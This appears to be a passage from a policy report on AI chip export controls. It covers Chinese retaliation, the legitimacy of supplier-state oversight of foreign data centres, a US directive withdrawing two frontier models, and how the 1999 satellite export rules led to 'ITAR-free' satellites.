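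Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting, which the Commerce Department denies. They also found the department had not added a company to the Entity List in more than a year. Their sources said Lutnick feared escalating the trade war with China. Trump told reporters that he understood "both sides", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*.

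BIS issued its rule on rented computing three days after Bessent's interview, on the day Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping. Trump often takes such action before these meetings, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The timing leaves allies and buyers unsure whether the rule is settled policy or something the US might trade away in negotiations.

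Some members of Congress want to take discretion over chip exports away from the executive. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a say in exports of AI chips to China and other countries of concern. The version its sponsors hoped to put in the defence bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months, down from two years, according to a July news report reproduced by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The original MATCH Act would have written into law a presumption of denial for leading Chinese chipmakers and all their affiliates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would find a commitment in law easier to believe, because a commerce secretary could not waive it to calm a trade dispute.

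### What China can withhold

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over minerals. Gallium and germanium are minor metals used in specialised chips and optical equipment. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets that chipmaking machines use for precise movement. China refines most of the world's rare earths and nearly all its gallium. Since 2023, its export restrictions on these minerals have closely followed moves by the United States and its allies.

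| Date | American or allied move | Chinese move |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Dutch licensing of DUV machines | Licences for gallium and germanium exports |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and 140 additions to the Entity List | Ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States |
| April 2025 | Large new tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| September and October 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to affiliates | Controls on more rare earths and on foreign goods containing them |

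The timing does not prove that each Chinese move was retaliation, but the 2024 ban came one day after the American announcement.

China's controls of October 2025 went furthest. The commerce ministry announced that goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. The usual American threshold for foreign goods with American parts is 25 per cent. The ministry planned to decide case by case on uses in the most advanced processors and memory, in the machines that make them, and in AI with potential military applications. On paper, China had claimed a veto over much of the supply chain that the United States regulates, using the same legal method.

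The Nexperia case began a few days earlier and showed the kind of retaliation an ally might face. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take powers over Nexperia's decisions, citing fears that its Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's output. Within weeks, carmakers warned of stoppages and Honda cut production in North America. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

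Dutch court papers record that American officials told the Netherlands in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the coming extension of the Entity List. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure. China retaliated against the Netherlands, and the United States soon afterwards suspended the extension as part of its own deal with China.

### The truce and what each side gave up

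Trump and Xi made the bargain in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the Entity List extension and port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and halved a 20 per cent tariff. China suspended its October controls and its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States, and promised to buy soybeans. The United States kept its limits on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, while China kept the rare earth licensing it had begun in April and so could tighten supply again without announcing new measures.

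In September, Bessent announced that the truce, due to expire on 10 November 2026, would run until 10 January 2027. He said that China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews.com, *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to match (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Two days earlier, China had promised "necessary measures" in response to the new rule on rented computing.

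### Whether mutual dependence blocks oversight

Retaliation has so far limited the escalation of export controls without undoing the main ones. China's mineral restrictions helped get an American enforcement rule suspended, but did not win it the most advanced chips or EUV machines. If Curi and Caputo's sources are right, fear of further retaliation also kept companies off the Entity List for a year. That is a serious weakness in an oversight system, because inspections achieve little if officials are afraid to act on the findings.

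The risk of retaliation depends on whom the supplier states want to oversee. Malaysia or Brazil cannot stop the world's chip production, and China has little reason to use its leverage to defend a data centre that serves local or American customers. China objected to the November rule because it restricts Chinese companies wherever they rent computing power. Rules that treated all large customers alike would give China less reason to object, but they would also cover American developers, and the United States has not proposed that.

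Supplier states probably cannot impose oversight inside China. The mere suspicion of a tracking device started the H20 dispute, and a demand for inspectors would be far more intrusive. China could also retaliate by withholding minerals. Oversight there would therefore need an agreement, which the US and Chinese governments have some reason to seek because they depend on each other and each can do the other serious harm. At Busan, they showed that they were willing to ease restrictions on each other to avoid that harm.

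Buyers could probably replace Chinese gallium much sooner than China could replace EUV machines. China's mineral leverage may therefore fade first, which gives China a reason to bargain early and the United States a reason to wait. A truce that the parties renew for two months at a time also works better for soybean trade than for inspections, which would take years to set up and would require each side to reveal information it could not take back.

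American negotiators would also need something to offer. Under the January rule, they could in principle make H200 licences depend on inspections. If Congress enacted the 18-month ban on more advanced chips, negotiators could not offer those chips while it lasted, whatever China agreed to in return.

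## Whether oversight by supplier states can be legitimate

If the supplier states agreed on terms and kept to them, they could make a Malaysian cloud company or a Brazilian university choose between accepting inspections and getting no new chips. The fifth premise of the argument for oversight depends on whether they would have the right to do this. That right also matters in practice, because the supplier states would need companies and governments abroad to report honestly and to enforce rules written without them.

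### The right to rule and acceptance in fact

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006) distinguish two meanings of "legitimate". An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has this right. Opinion polls and diplomatic statements are evidence of that belief, but they cannot show that it is correct.

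Obeying a rule is also different from accepting the rule-maker's right to make it. Suppose a Malaysian operator thinks an American reporting rule is pointless but files its customer list anyway. It may fear losing its supply of chips, want a good reputation with Nvidia, or accept that the agency is entitled to make such rules. If it accepts that, it has what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, one that holds whatever it thinks of the particular rule. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart while penalties are likely, but the difference shows when breaking the rule would be profitable and hard to detect.

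Buchanan and Keohane also set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. People disagree about what justice requires, and if they supported only fully just institutions, they would have almost none to support. Some unfairness in the supplier states' rules therefore does not by itself make their oversight illegitimate, though legitimacy still requires more than useful rules.

### Tests of a right to rule

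Buchanan and Keohane reject the simplest test of an institution's legitimacy, the consent of all states. Many governments abuse their own people and so have no legitimacy to pass on, and requiring unanimity would give tyrannies a veto. The consent of democratic states is a better test, but a weak democracy may have little choice about joining if staying out would do it serious harm. Worldwide democracy is not feasible for now. They therefore presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the ongoing consent of democracies that respect rights, and they add further criteria.

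*Minimal moral acceptability* requires that an institution not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence.

*Comparative benefit* means that it provides something people could not otherwise get. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better.

*Institutional integrity* means that an institution's conduct roughly matches its declared procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane's examples of failure include the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s, which enforced its lending terms less strictly for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

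Outsiders must also be able to check all this, so the institution must publish usable information, justify its main policies in public and let critics challenge even the standards by which it is judged. It also matters to whom the institution is accountable. The World Bank has long answered to its biggest donors, which does little for the people its lending affects.

The more of these criteria an institution meets, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane would still accept an institution that failed one or two of them if there were no acceptable alternative, if going without it would be bad enough, and if it were able and willing to correct the failure.

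They had multilateral bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) in mind, so applying their standard to one country's export office extends it beyond the cases they considered. Keohane later adapted the standard for places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. A national agency that rules foreigners is probably harder to justify than the WTO, whose members at least chose to join.

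Another principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision seriously affects should have a say in it. That includes a buyer who is refused chips, but also anyone whom a dangerous AI system might harm, which could be almost everybody. The principle would therefore give a Kenyan a say over data centres in Texas as well as over chip licences for Nairobi. It doesn't settle how much say each person should have. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, points out that on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, a law would be illegitimate if people with unequal stakes in it had equal votes. Buchanan and Keohane do not require that everyone affected take part, though they expect their standard to widen participation.

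The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit starts from freedom instead. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without any check, even if it never does. The standard example is an enslaved person with a kind master. By this standard, a country that received every chip it ordered would still be dominated if officials in Washington could stop the supply at will. To escape that domination, the country would need published criteria, reasons for each decision, somewhere to appeal, or another seller.

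The last of these complicates the whole argument. Oversight through chokepoints works because buyers have no other seller, which also exposes them to unchecked power. The stronger the second and third premises are, the more safeguards are needed to support the fifth.

### The case for starting with a few states

Catastrophic harm crosses borders, so if someone used a poorly guarded model to design a pathogen, most of the victims would probably live in countries that had never agreed to the risk. A government that refuses all supervision of its data centres therefore imposes a risk on other countries without their consent, just as the supplier states would impose oversight on that government without its consent.

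Universal bodies also take a long time to set up. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) note that negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three years, after seven years without serious talks. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow nearly 16-fold in three years. Bernabei et al. think agreement among a subset of states, such as the United States and its allies, may be politically easier than a universal scheme.

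States may also decide what leaves their territory. Shivam Kumar, an Indian law student and critic of the American controls, accepts in *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that this right is generally recognised and that international law limits it only modestly. But most AI chips leave from Taiwan, so the right supports a Taiwanese decision to refuse a buyer in Brazil much better than it supports an American decision to do so. The argument therefore becomes stronger if Taiwan, the Netherlands and the other supplier states adopt the rules as their own law.

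The right to refuse a sale can include a right to set conditions. Governments that sell weapons often make the buyer promise not to pass them on, and few people object. Conditions are harder to judge when they would let foreign inspectors into a buyer's civilian industry for years and the buyer has no other supplier.

A small group of states can begin oversight and admit others later. Kumar gives a partial precedent in the move from CoCom, which gave the states it targeted no part in its decisions, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which brought in more states, published its lists and reviewed them regularly. But that move came only after CoCom had lasted more than forty years. A promise to open the group later would be easier to believe if the founders fixed a date, or if their powers lapsed unless the buyers voted to renew them.

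Buchanan and Keohane offer this case some support. They think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that act inside an institution than outside one. The United States will control chip exports whether or not anyone builds an oversight body, so buyers might be better off with shared rules, even if they had little part in writing them. Buchanan and Keohane also make allowances for grim circumstances, which fits an emergency measure fairly well, provided the supplier states are willing to correct its faults.

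### Consent and appeal

Kumar's essay mainly criticizes the three-tier system of the Diffusion Framework, in which the United States sorted every country. No rule of international law governed the sorting, and countries in the middle tier had no right to an explanation and nowhere to contest their placement. BIS invited comments, but foreign governments had no real way to challenge the framework's basic premises. Kumar compares the tiers to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divided the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. The essay takes no position on whether the American controls are good policy.

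On this view, the tiers undermined sovereign equality, which Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter recognises, and the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986. Kumar argues that if one state rations the computing power a modern economy needs, it can in effect cancel that right by executive order.

Neither principle settles the matter. Sovereign equality gives states equal legal standing, but it doesn't oblige them to trade on equal terms. The 1986 declaration is not a binding treaty, and the United States cast the only vote against it. Buchanan and Keohane warn against assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something merely because it could. Refusing AI chips also seems compatible with their minimal moral test for now, though that could change if farming or medicine in poor countries came to depend on the chips. But Kumar's complaint doesn't depend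 on anyone owing Brazil chips. BIS can use its foreign direct product rule to stop a willing Taiwanese seller from supplying a willing Brazilian buyer, and such interference needs more justification than declining to sell.

The framework's caps are gone, but BIS still has the power to sort countries and used it again in November 2026, when it named five.

Many governments have asked for access to AI computing and a voice in setting AI rules. The UN's advisory body on AI called for "federated access" to compute, and an early draft of the UN's Global Digital Compact promised cooperation on it among developing countries, as Bernabei and colleagues report. More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at India's AI summit in 2026, which made democratising compute an objective. The South African institute SAIIA describes the sovereignty of African and most BRICS countries over AI as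 "rented", and reports that BRICS wants AI rules anchored in the UN rather than in bodies led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. It concedes that none of these initiatives has added "a chip fabricator or a megawatt". Both access and a voice are compatible with supervision that buyers help to design.

Requiring every state's consent would let Russia or North Korea block any scheme, so defenders of the suppliers can reasonably reject that test. But that is no reason for Washington not to seek the consent of democracies such as Brazil and India. Even a signed agreement might not be enough, because a government that needs chips can hardly feel free to refuse an offer like the Diffusion Framework's doubled chip cap.

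A state could in theory challenge export controls at the WTO. Trade rules have a broad exception for national security, and in a case about Russia, a WTO panel rejected the American view that each state is the sole judge of when the exception applies. But the panel left states wide discretion, no panel has yet applied these rules to AI chips, and the WTO's appeals body no longer functions. Companies have somewhat more recourse than countries. They can ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to reconsider a license refusal or to take them off the Entity List, though American law exempts most export control decisions from the usual court review.

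An overseer sometimes has to act before anyone can hear an appeal, but it could still stop a shipment in a day and defend the decision to an independent panel a month later. Kumar asks for at least a published basis for decisions, participation by the affected states and some procedure for review, none of which has to wait for a universal treaty. Kumar also worries that principled criteria would be another way of sorting countries, and that powerful states would shape them. Powerful states probably would, but on Pettit's account it matters a great deal whether a country can contest the rule used to sort it.

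### Purposes that change

A buyer who agrees to inspections for safety reasons needs to know that the findings will not help American trade negotiators or American competitors. Recent practice, such as the fee on H200 sales and the abandoned plan to ask for investment in American data centres, gives little assurance of that.

Governments nearly always have mixed motives, and a security rule that also raises money may still improve security. The integrity test is meant for egregious gaps between what a state says and what it does, and a single fee doesn't establish a pattern. The November 2026 rule's exemption for American companies is harder to defend on safety grounds. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the effect in Singapore as a two-tier market that favours Amazon, Microsoft and Google over local operators. BIS can hold an American parent company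 to account more easily than a Singaporean one, which gives some reason for the exemption. But the exemption also sends business to American companies, and a Singaporean competitor can't tell which reason mattered more.

Congress could reduce the suspicion by writing into law what inspectors may look for and whom they may tell, so that a new president or trade policy could not change the purpose of the inspections.

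### Whether the suppliers oversee themselves

Oversight meant to prevent catastrophe would have to cover the United States first, since most of the world's AI compute is there, but the export rules do not limit what American developers train. This is a serious weakness by the test of comparative benefit, because a scheme that leaves out most frontier AI development can prevent only a small part of the danger.

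The United States has the beginnings of an oversight system at home. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, written for an Indian policy newsletter, that the agencies then had to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model was covered. The order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, which Just Security argues the administration could not lawfully have created without statutory authority.

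Ten days later, on 12 June, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A directive issued under export control law ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access, including those in the United States and on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which it thought other public models could also find.

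Anthropic switched off both models for every customer instead of trying to separate users by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, which describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Willison (2026) reproduces a company notice showing that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

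On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners, at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's models will not treat a request as optional. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from another part of the political spectrum. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration technology adviser, called the approval process "almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reports.

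The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders can't check an institution against rules they have never seen, so the framework fails Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of openness almost completely. The chip controls do better because BIS at least publishes its rules and lists.

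The episode partly answers the charge that supplier states exempt themselves. The American government stopped two leading American models within hours, far faster than any supplier state could stop a data centre abroad. The Center for American Progress acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

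But the directive only restricted who could use finished models. It didn't limit how much compute Anthropic could use or what it could train next. It also applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access because of how Anthropic complied. An American law with published standards would fix some of these problems. Conner proposes a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Those checks would mainly protect American companies and citizens, and would do little for foreign users, such as a hospital in Rotterdam that lost a model it relied on.

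Allied governments took the withdrawal as a warning. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models critical infrastructure that they needed to control better. The privacy professionals' association IAPP published a calmer reading, in which the US government was making a disputed safety intervention with the wrong legal tool, probably the only one available, and had no plan to cut Europe off, since the models were just as unavailable in America. This seems the better explanation of the motive, but it would not reassure anyone who shared Pettit's concern, because the allies depended on Washington's goodwill whatever its intentions.

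### How the countries named in November 2026 responded

BIS named five countries in the November rule: Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The first four complied a good deal, mostly for reasons other than a belief in Washington's right to rule.

Malaysia had the most to lose. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), and 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 alone (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Three days before BIS announced the rule, bankers were saying that about half of the financing deals for new data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

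Speaking in Shenzhen two days after the announcement, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply and asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry did not yet fully understand the rules, but the government was preparing to pass them on. It planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated what it wanted, as Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports.

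Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected firms and exploring "trusted access" to chips for Singaporean companies. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to break other countries' laws, including export controls. Of the responses, this statement comes closest to accepting that American rules deserve respect whatever their content, though Singapore also has a reputation as a business hub to protect. Garekar reports a complaint from Singapore's home affairs ministry that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its own investigation into server sales, despite repeated requests.

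Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" for the rule, did not want to become a hub for passing American goods to China, and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports both responses and adds that Indonesian officials had raided a local subsidiary of Megaspeed earlier in the year, in an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks with no GPUs.

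Brazil is the only one of the five outside South-East Asia. In July, before BIS listed it, Brazil joined 28 other countries in founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative based in Shanghai. SAIIA reports that Russia and South Africa also joined and that the United States did not. Joining was a choice about who should write the rules for AI, and it did not reduce Brazil's access to American chips.

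Governments that depend on American chips have little reason to challenge the rule openly, so their polite statements are weak evidence of whether officials consider it legitimate. The statements do show that supplier states can get cooperation without consent, at least for a while and from governments that also want to stop smuggling.

### What low legitimacy costs

An operator that wants to hide a customer has to weigh the profit against the risk. If g is the profit, q the chance of discovery and f the penalty, then hiding the customer pays when

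g > q × f.

Suppose a customer is worth $10 million to an operator and the penalty for hiding that customer is $100 million. Hiding the customer is profitable if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. BIS might discover 5 per cent of such cases working from Washington with exporters' reports. If the host government searched company registers, customs files and the building itself, that might rise to 20 per cent, and hiding would no longer be profitable. These numbers are invented, but they show why a host government's attitude can matter more than a larger fine. An employee who thinks the rule is fair may also report a breach that nobody else would have found.

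Only Indonesian officials could lawfully enter the Megaspeed subsidiary's premises and find the empty racks. Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips even before the November rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would give an overseer better information than BIS can collect from abroad, if Malaysia chose to share it. A ministry that thinks the rules serve American companies can formally comply while sending few inspectors and answering requests slowly. Singapore's complaint about the FBI suggests that goodwill can run out quickly when one side provides most of the help.

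Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that researchers underrate host countries such as India and Singapore. If developers train highly capable AI in data centres there, those countries' domestic rules matter for everyone's safety. Such countries also influence international rules by how they describe a problem. In climate talks, for example, the idea that cutting carbon would hold back growth affected what could be agreed. Governments could similarly affect agreements on compute oversight if they came to see it as slowing development.

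Low legitimacy also gives countries a reason to leave. Kerry (2026) was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed American surveillance in 2013. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry recalls that President Obama tried to calm the public by saying that one programme did not apply to American citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later published far more about its surveillance and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to America. Kerry expects the Anthropic directive to have a similar effect, and reports that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control.

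More countries want to end their dependence on foreign AI suppliers than are able to. SAIIA cites a Stanford survey which found that most commercial offers of "sovereign" AI only rearrange the dependence, since the chips and expertise stay foreign. Cassava Technologies, an African company, runs its AI factory on Nvidia hardware and has Nvidia as a shareholder. American models are easier to replace than chips. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from China's DeepSeek, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama. Both are open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off once someone has downloaded them. An overseer would still have some leverage over these countries because they need new chips, but it could no longer count on an American developer to report how people there use the models.

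## Satellites built without American parts after 1999

Critics of export controls often cite commercial satellites as a case in which buyers permanently left a supplier whose exports were restricted. In 1999 the United States returned communications satellites to its export rules for weapons, after a few years under looser civilian rules. Within a few years a French company was advertising satellites without the controlled American parts, and the American share of the market had fallen. The controls cost American companies sales, but they explain less of the fall than the industry claimed. Some of the French satellites also turned out to contain controlled American parts.

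### Why Congress put satellites on the munitions list

The State Department licenses exports of military goods under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are stricter than the Commerce Department's rules for civilian technology. ITAR covered communications satellites from 1976, and the government moved their licensing to the Commerce Department in stages between 1992 and 1996, as Dwyer, Gettliffe and colleagues (2012) recount in *The Global Impact of ITAR on the For-Profit and Non-Profit Space Communities*. By then, American companies were launching some of their satellites on Chinese Long March rockets under an agreement President Reagan had signed in 1988.

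In 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying a satellite from the American company Hughes, and in 1996 another failed with one from Space Systems/Loral. According to Hoffner (2020) in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, a CSIS commentary, an insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would insure more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee. Loral, Hughes and other Western companies sent experts, but no US officials took part. The companies' licences covered their satellites but not advice about the rocket, and such advice might also help China build better missiles. Burris (2010), in *Tilting at windmills*, says only that the advice "may have improved" Chinese missiles.

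A congressional inquiry, the Cox Committee, concluded that Loral and Hughes had violated ITAR. Loral later paid the government $20 million, and Boeing paid $32 million over the Hughes case. In 1998 Congress passed a defence act that returned all commercial satellites and their components to the munitions list and barred the president from removing them. Marion Blakey, head of the Aerospace Industries Association, later objected in Breaking Defense that the companies had passed on data about rockets, not satellites. Congress had nevertheless restricted satellite sales to every country, including allies.

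### How one part brought in the whole satellite

The law firm Milbank's *ITAR Reform* explains that a foreign product containing an ITAR-controlled part becomes subject to ITAR itself. ITAR applied however small the share of American parts was, whereas the Commerce Department's rules usually had a 25 per cent threshold. If a French company put one American chip in a satellite, it needed the State Department's permission to sell the satellite or send it to a launch site, and it could not launch it from China at all.

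The act also led to ordinary components being treated as munitions. Chao (2009), in *Export Controls on Satellite Technology*, told Congress that even a simple bolt counted as one, which the law's drafters had not intended. Some members of Congress thought this was reasonable. Defense Daily reports that Representative Dana Rohrabacher said bolts and gyroscopes had been "pivotal technologies" for China's missiles.

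American satellite makers also needed a licence just to discuss technical details with a foreign customer or insurer. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which draws on a Commerce Department survey of 202 companies and business units, found that the average wait for this licence had grown to more than three months. The State Department refused fewer than 1 per cent of ITAR applications from 2003 to 2006, but American companies still lost sales, mainly because customers who wanted bids within a few weeks could not wait. Some foreign governments set short deadlines to protect their own manufacturers without openly excluding American ones, according to the Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry*.

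### What European makers sold

In 2001 the French company Alcatel Space, which later became part of Thales Alenia Space, announced a version of its Spacebus satellite without ITAR-controlled parts. According to the FAA's *Semi-Annual Launch Report* (2010), "ITAR-free" satellites let buyers choose any rocket, including Chinese ones, without risking delays in Washington. They were communications satellites for geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

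Thales had launched six of them by the end of October 2010:

| Satellite | Owner | Launch | Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apstar 6 | APT, Hong Kong | April 2005 | Long March |
| Chinasat 6B | Chinasat, China | July 2007 | Long March |
| Rascom-QAF 1 | RascomStar-QAF, Africa | December 2007 | Ariane 5 (European) |
| Chinasat 9 | Chinasat, China | June 2008 | Long March |
| Palapa-D | Indosat, Indonesia | August 2009 | Long March |
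| W3B | Eutelsat, France | October 2010 | Ariane 5 (European) |

A seventh, Eutelsat's W3C, later flew on a Long March rocket. China's own manufacturer also launched five satellites without American parts between 2006 and September 2010, including one each for Nigeria and Venezuela, though several developed serious faults in orbit.

The FAA put the extra cost of the early Thales satellites at about 6 per cent, while Thales told customers to expect no more than about 5 per cent, according to SpaceNews (2008). SpaceNews also reported that Thales sold Apstar 7 to APT as an ITAR-free satellite for €128.5 million, or $187.9 million. If that price included a premium of 5 or 6 per cent, avoiding the controlled parts cost about $9 million to $11 million. A Long March launch cost $15 million to $45 million less than one on an Ariane 5 or a Russian Proton, so a buyer willing to use a Chinese rocket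 could recover the premium and save at least $4 million more. The only benefit for buyers who preferred another rocket was avoiding American paperwork.

Few customers bought ITAR-free satellites, which made up 9 per cent of the geostationary communications satellites launched from 2005 to September 2010, compared with 83 per cent for satellites with American components. The FAA generally assumed that a Western satellite had American components unless its maker said otherwise. Most of the ITAR-free satellites belonged to Chinese operators, which had to use Chinese rockets, or to governments that had bought a satellite and launch together from China.

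Eutelsat was the only major Western operator to order ITAR-free satellites for Chinese launches. The head of Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, complained to the French president that the choice gave "credibility to Chinese rockets". Eutelsat's chief executive replied that the Chinese would guarantee a launch date and Arianespace would not.

Europe's other large satellite maker, EADS Astrium, did not follow Thales. The German company OHB planned an ITAR-free version of a smaller satellite, part-funded by nine European governments, but used some American components in the first model to save time and money. Europe made more progress with individual parts. The European Space Agency had long wanted its own source of every critical technology, and the 1999 rules gave it another reason to pay for replacements. One result was a star tracker, which works out the direction a satellite is pointing,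 with French parts in place of American ones. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) reports that European companies also took the lead in travelling wave tubes, which amplify a satellite's signals.

### The American parts inside

In 2008, the State Department began investigating whether Thales was illegally sending American hardware to China, according to SpaceNews. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over "ITAR-Free" Satellite* reports that the department asked for detailed designs, but Thales cited a French law that forbids companies from providing documents for foreign government investigations.

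In early 2012 the department warned Thales that it might refuse export licences to the company's American suppliers unless Thales cooperated, according to Reuters' *US squeezes French-led satellite maker over China*. Thales could avoid controlled parts in one product, but its space business, which had sales of about €2 billion a year, still needed them for its conventional satellites, so Washington had the same kind of leverage over Thales that it has over TSMC.

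In August 2013 the State Department announced a settlement with Aeroflex, a New York company that makes radiation-resistant electronics. The department had accused Aeroflex of 158 violations, most of which the company had reported itself. From 2001 to 2003 Aeroflex had shipped 100 chips to France, customised for the Spacebus 4000, the model used for all six satellites in the table. Some of the chips were later launched into orbit from China. Aeroflex had relied on Commerce Department guidance and treated the chips as civilian goods, but only the State Department could decide whether ITAR covered them. SpaceNews reports that Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million, half of which the State Department suspended because of what the company had spent on improving compliance.

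Thales said the same day that several American suppliers had misclassified parts since about 2000, and that the State Department had found no violation by Thales itself. According to SpaceNews, the company had previously accused the department of adding ordinary components to the munitions list to block sales to China. By then Thales had stopped selling the ITAR-free line.

Thales's satellites, the best-known example of replacing American technology, still contained American parts. Thales had tried to avoid parts on the munitions list, which is easier than avoiding all American parts, and relied on its suppliers to say which parts were listed. It still got the commercial benefit it wanted, because customers believed the label and China launched the satellites. For about a decade, American chips reached Chinese launch sites inside French satellites despite Washington's rule.

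### What the market-share figures count

Campaigners for reform used several figures for the American loss of market share, which measure different things.

| What the share counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial communications satellites built | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| Revenue from making all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
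| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| New orders for communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| Probably satellite exports | about 70% (1995) | under 30% (2005 or 2008) |

The fall from 83 to 50 per cent comes from *The effects of export control on the space industry*, a 2006 essay in The Space Review, which does not specify whether the share is of satellites or of money. The essay attributes a significant part of the decline to export rules, but also mentions the telecommunications slump and other countries' desire for their own satellite industries.

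The Air Force Research Laboratory took its revenue figures from the Satellite Industry Association, whose members wanted looser rules, and its launch figures from the FAA. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) uses the years 2002 to 2005 and leaves out 2006, so some later accounts report a fall in revenue share from 63 to 41 per cent.

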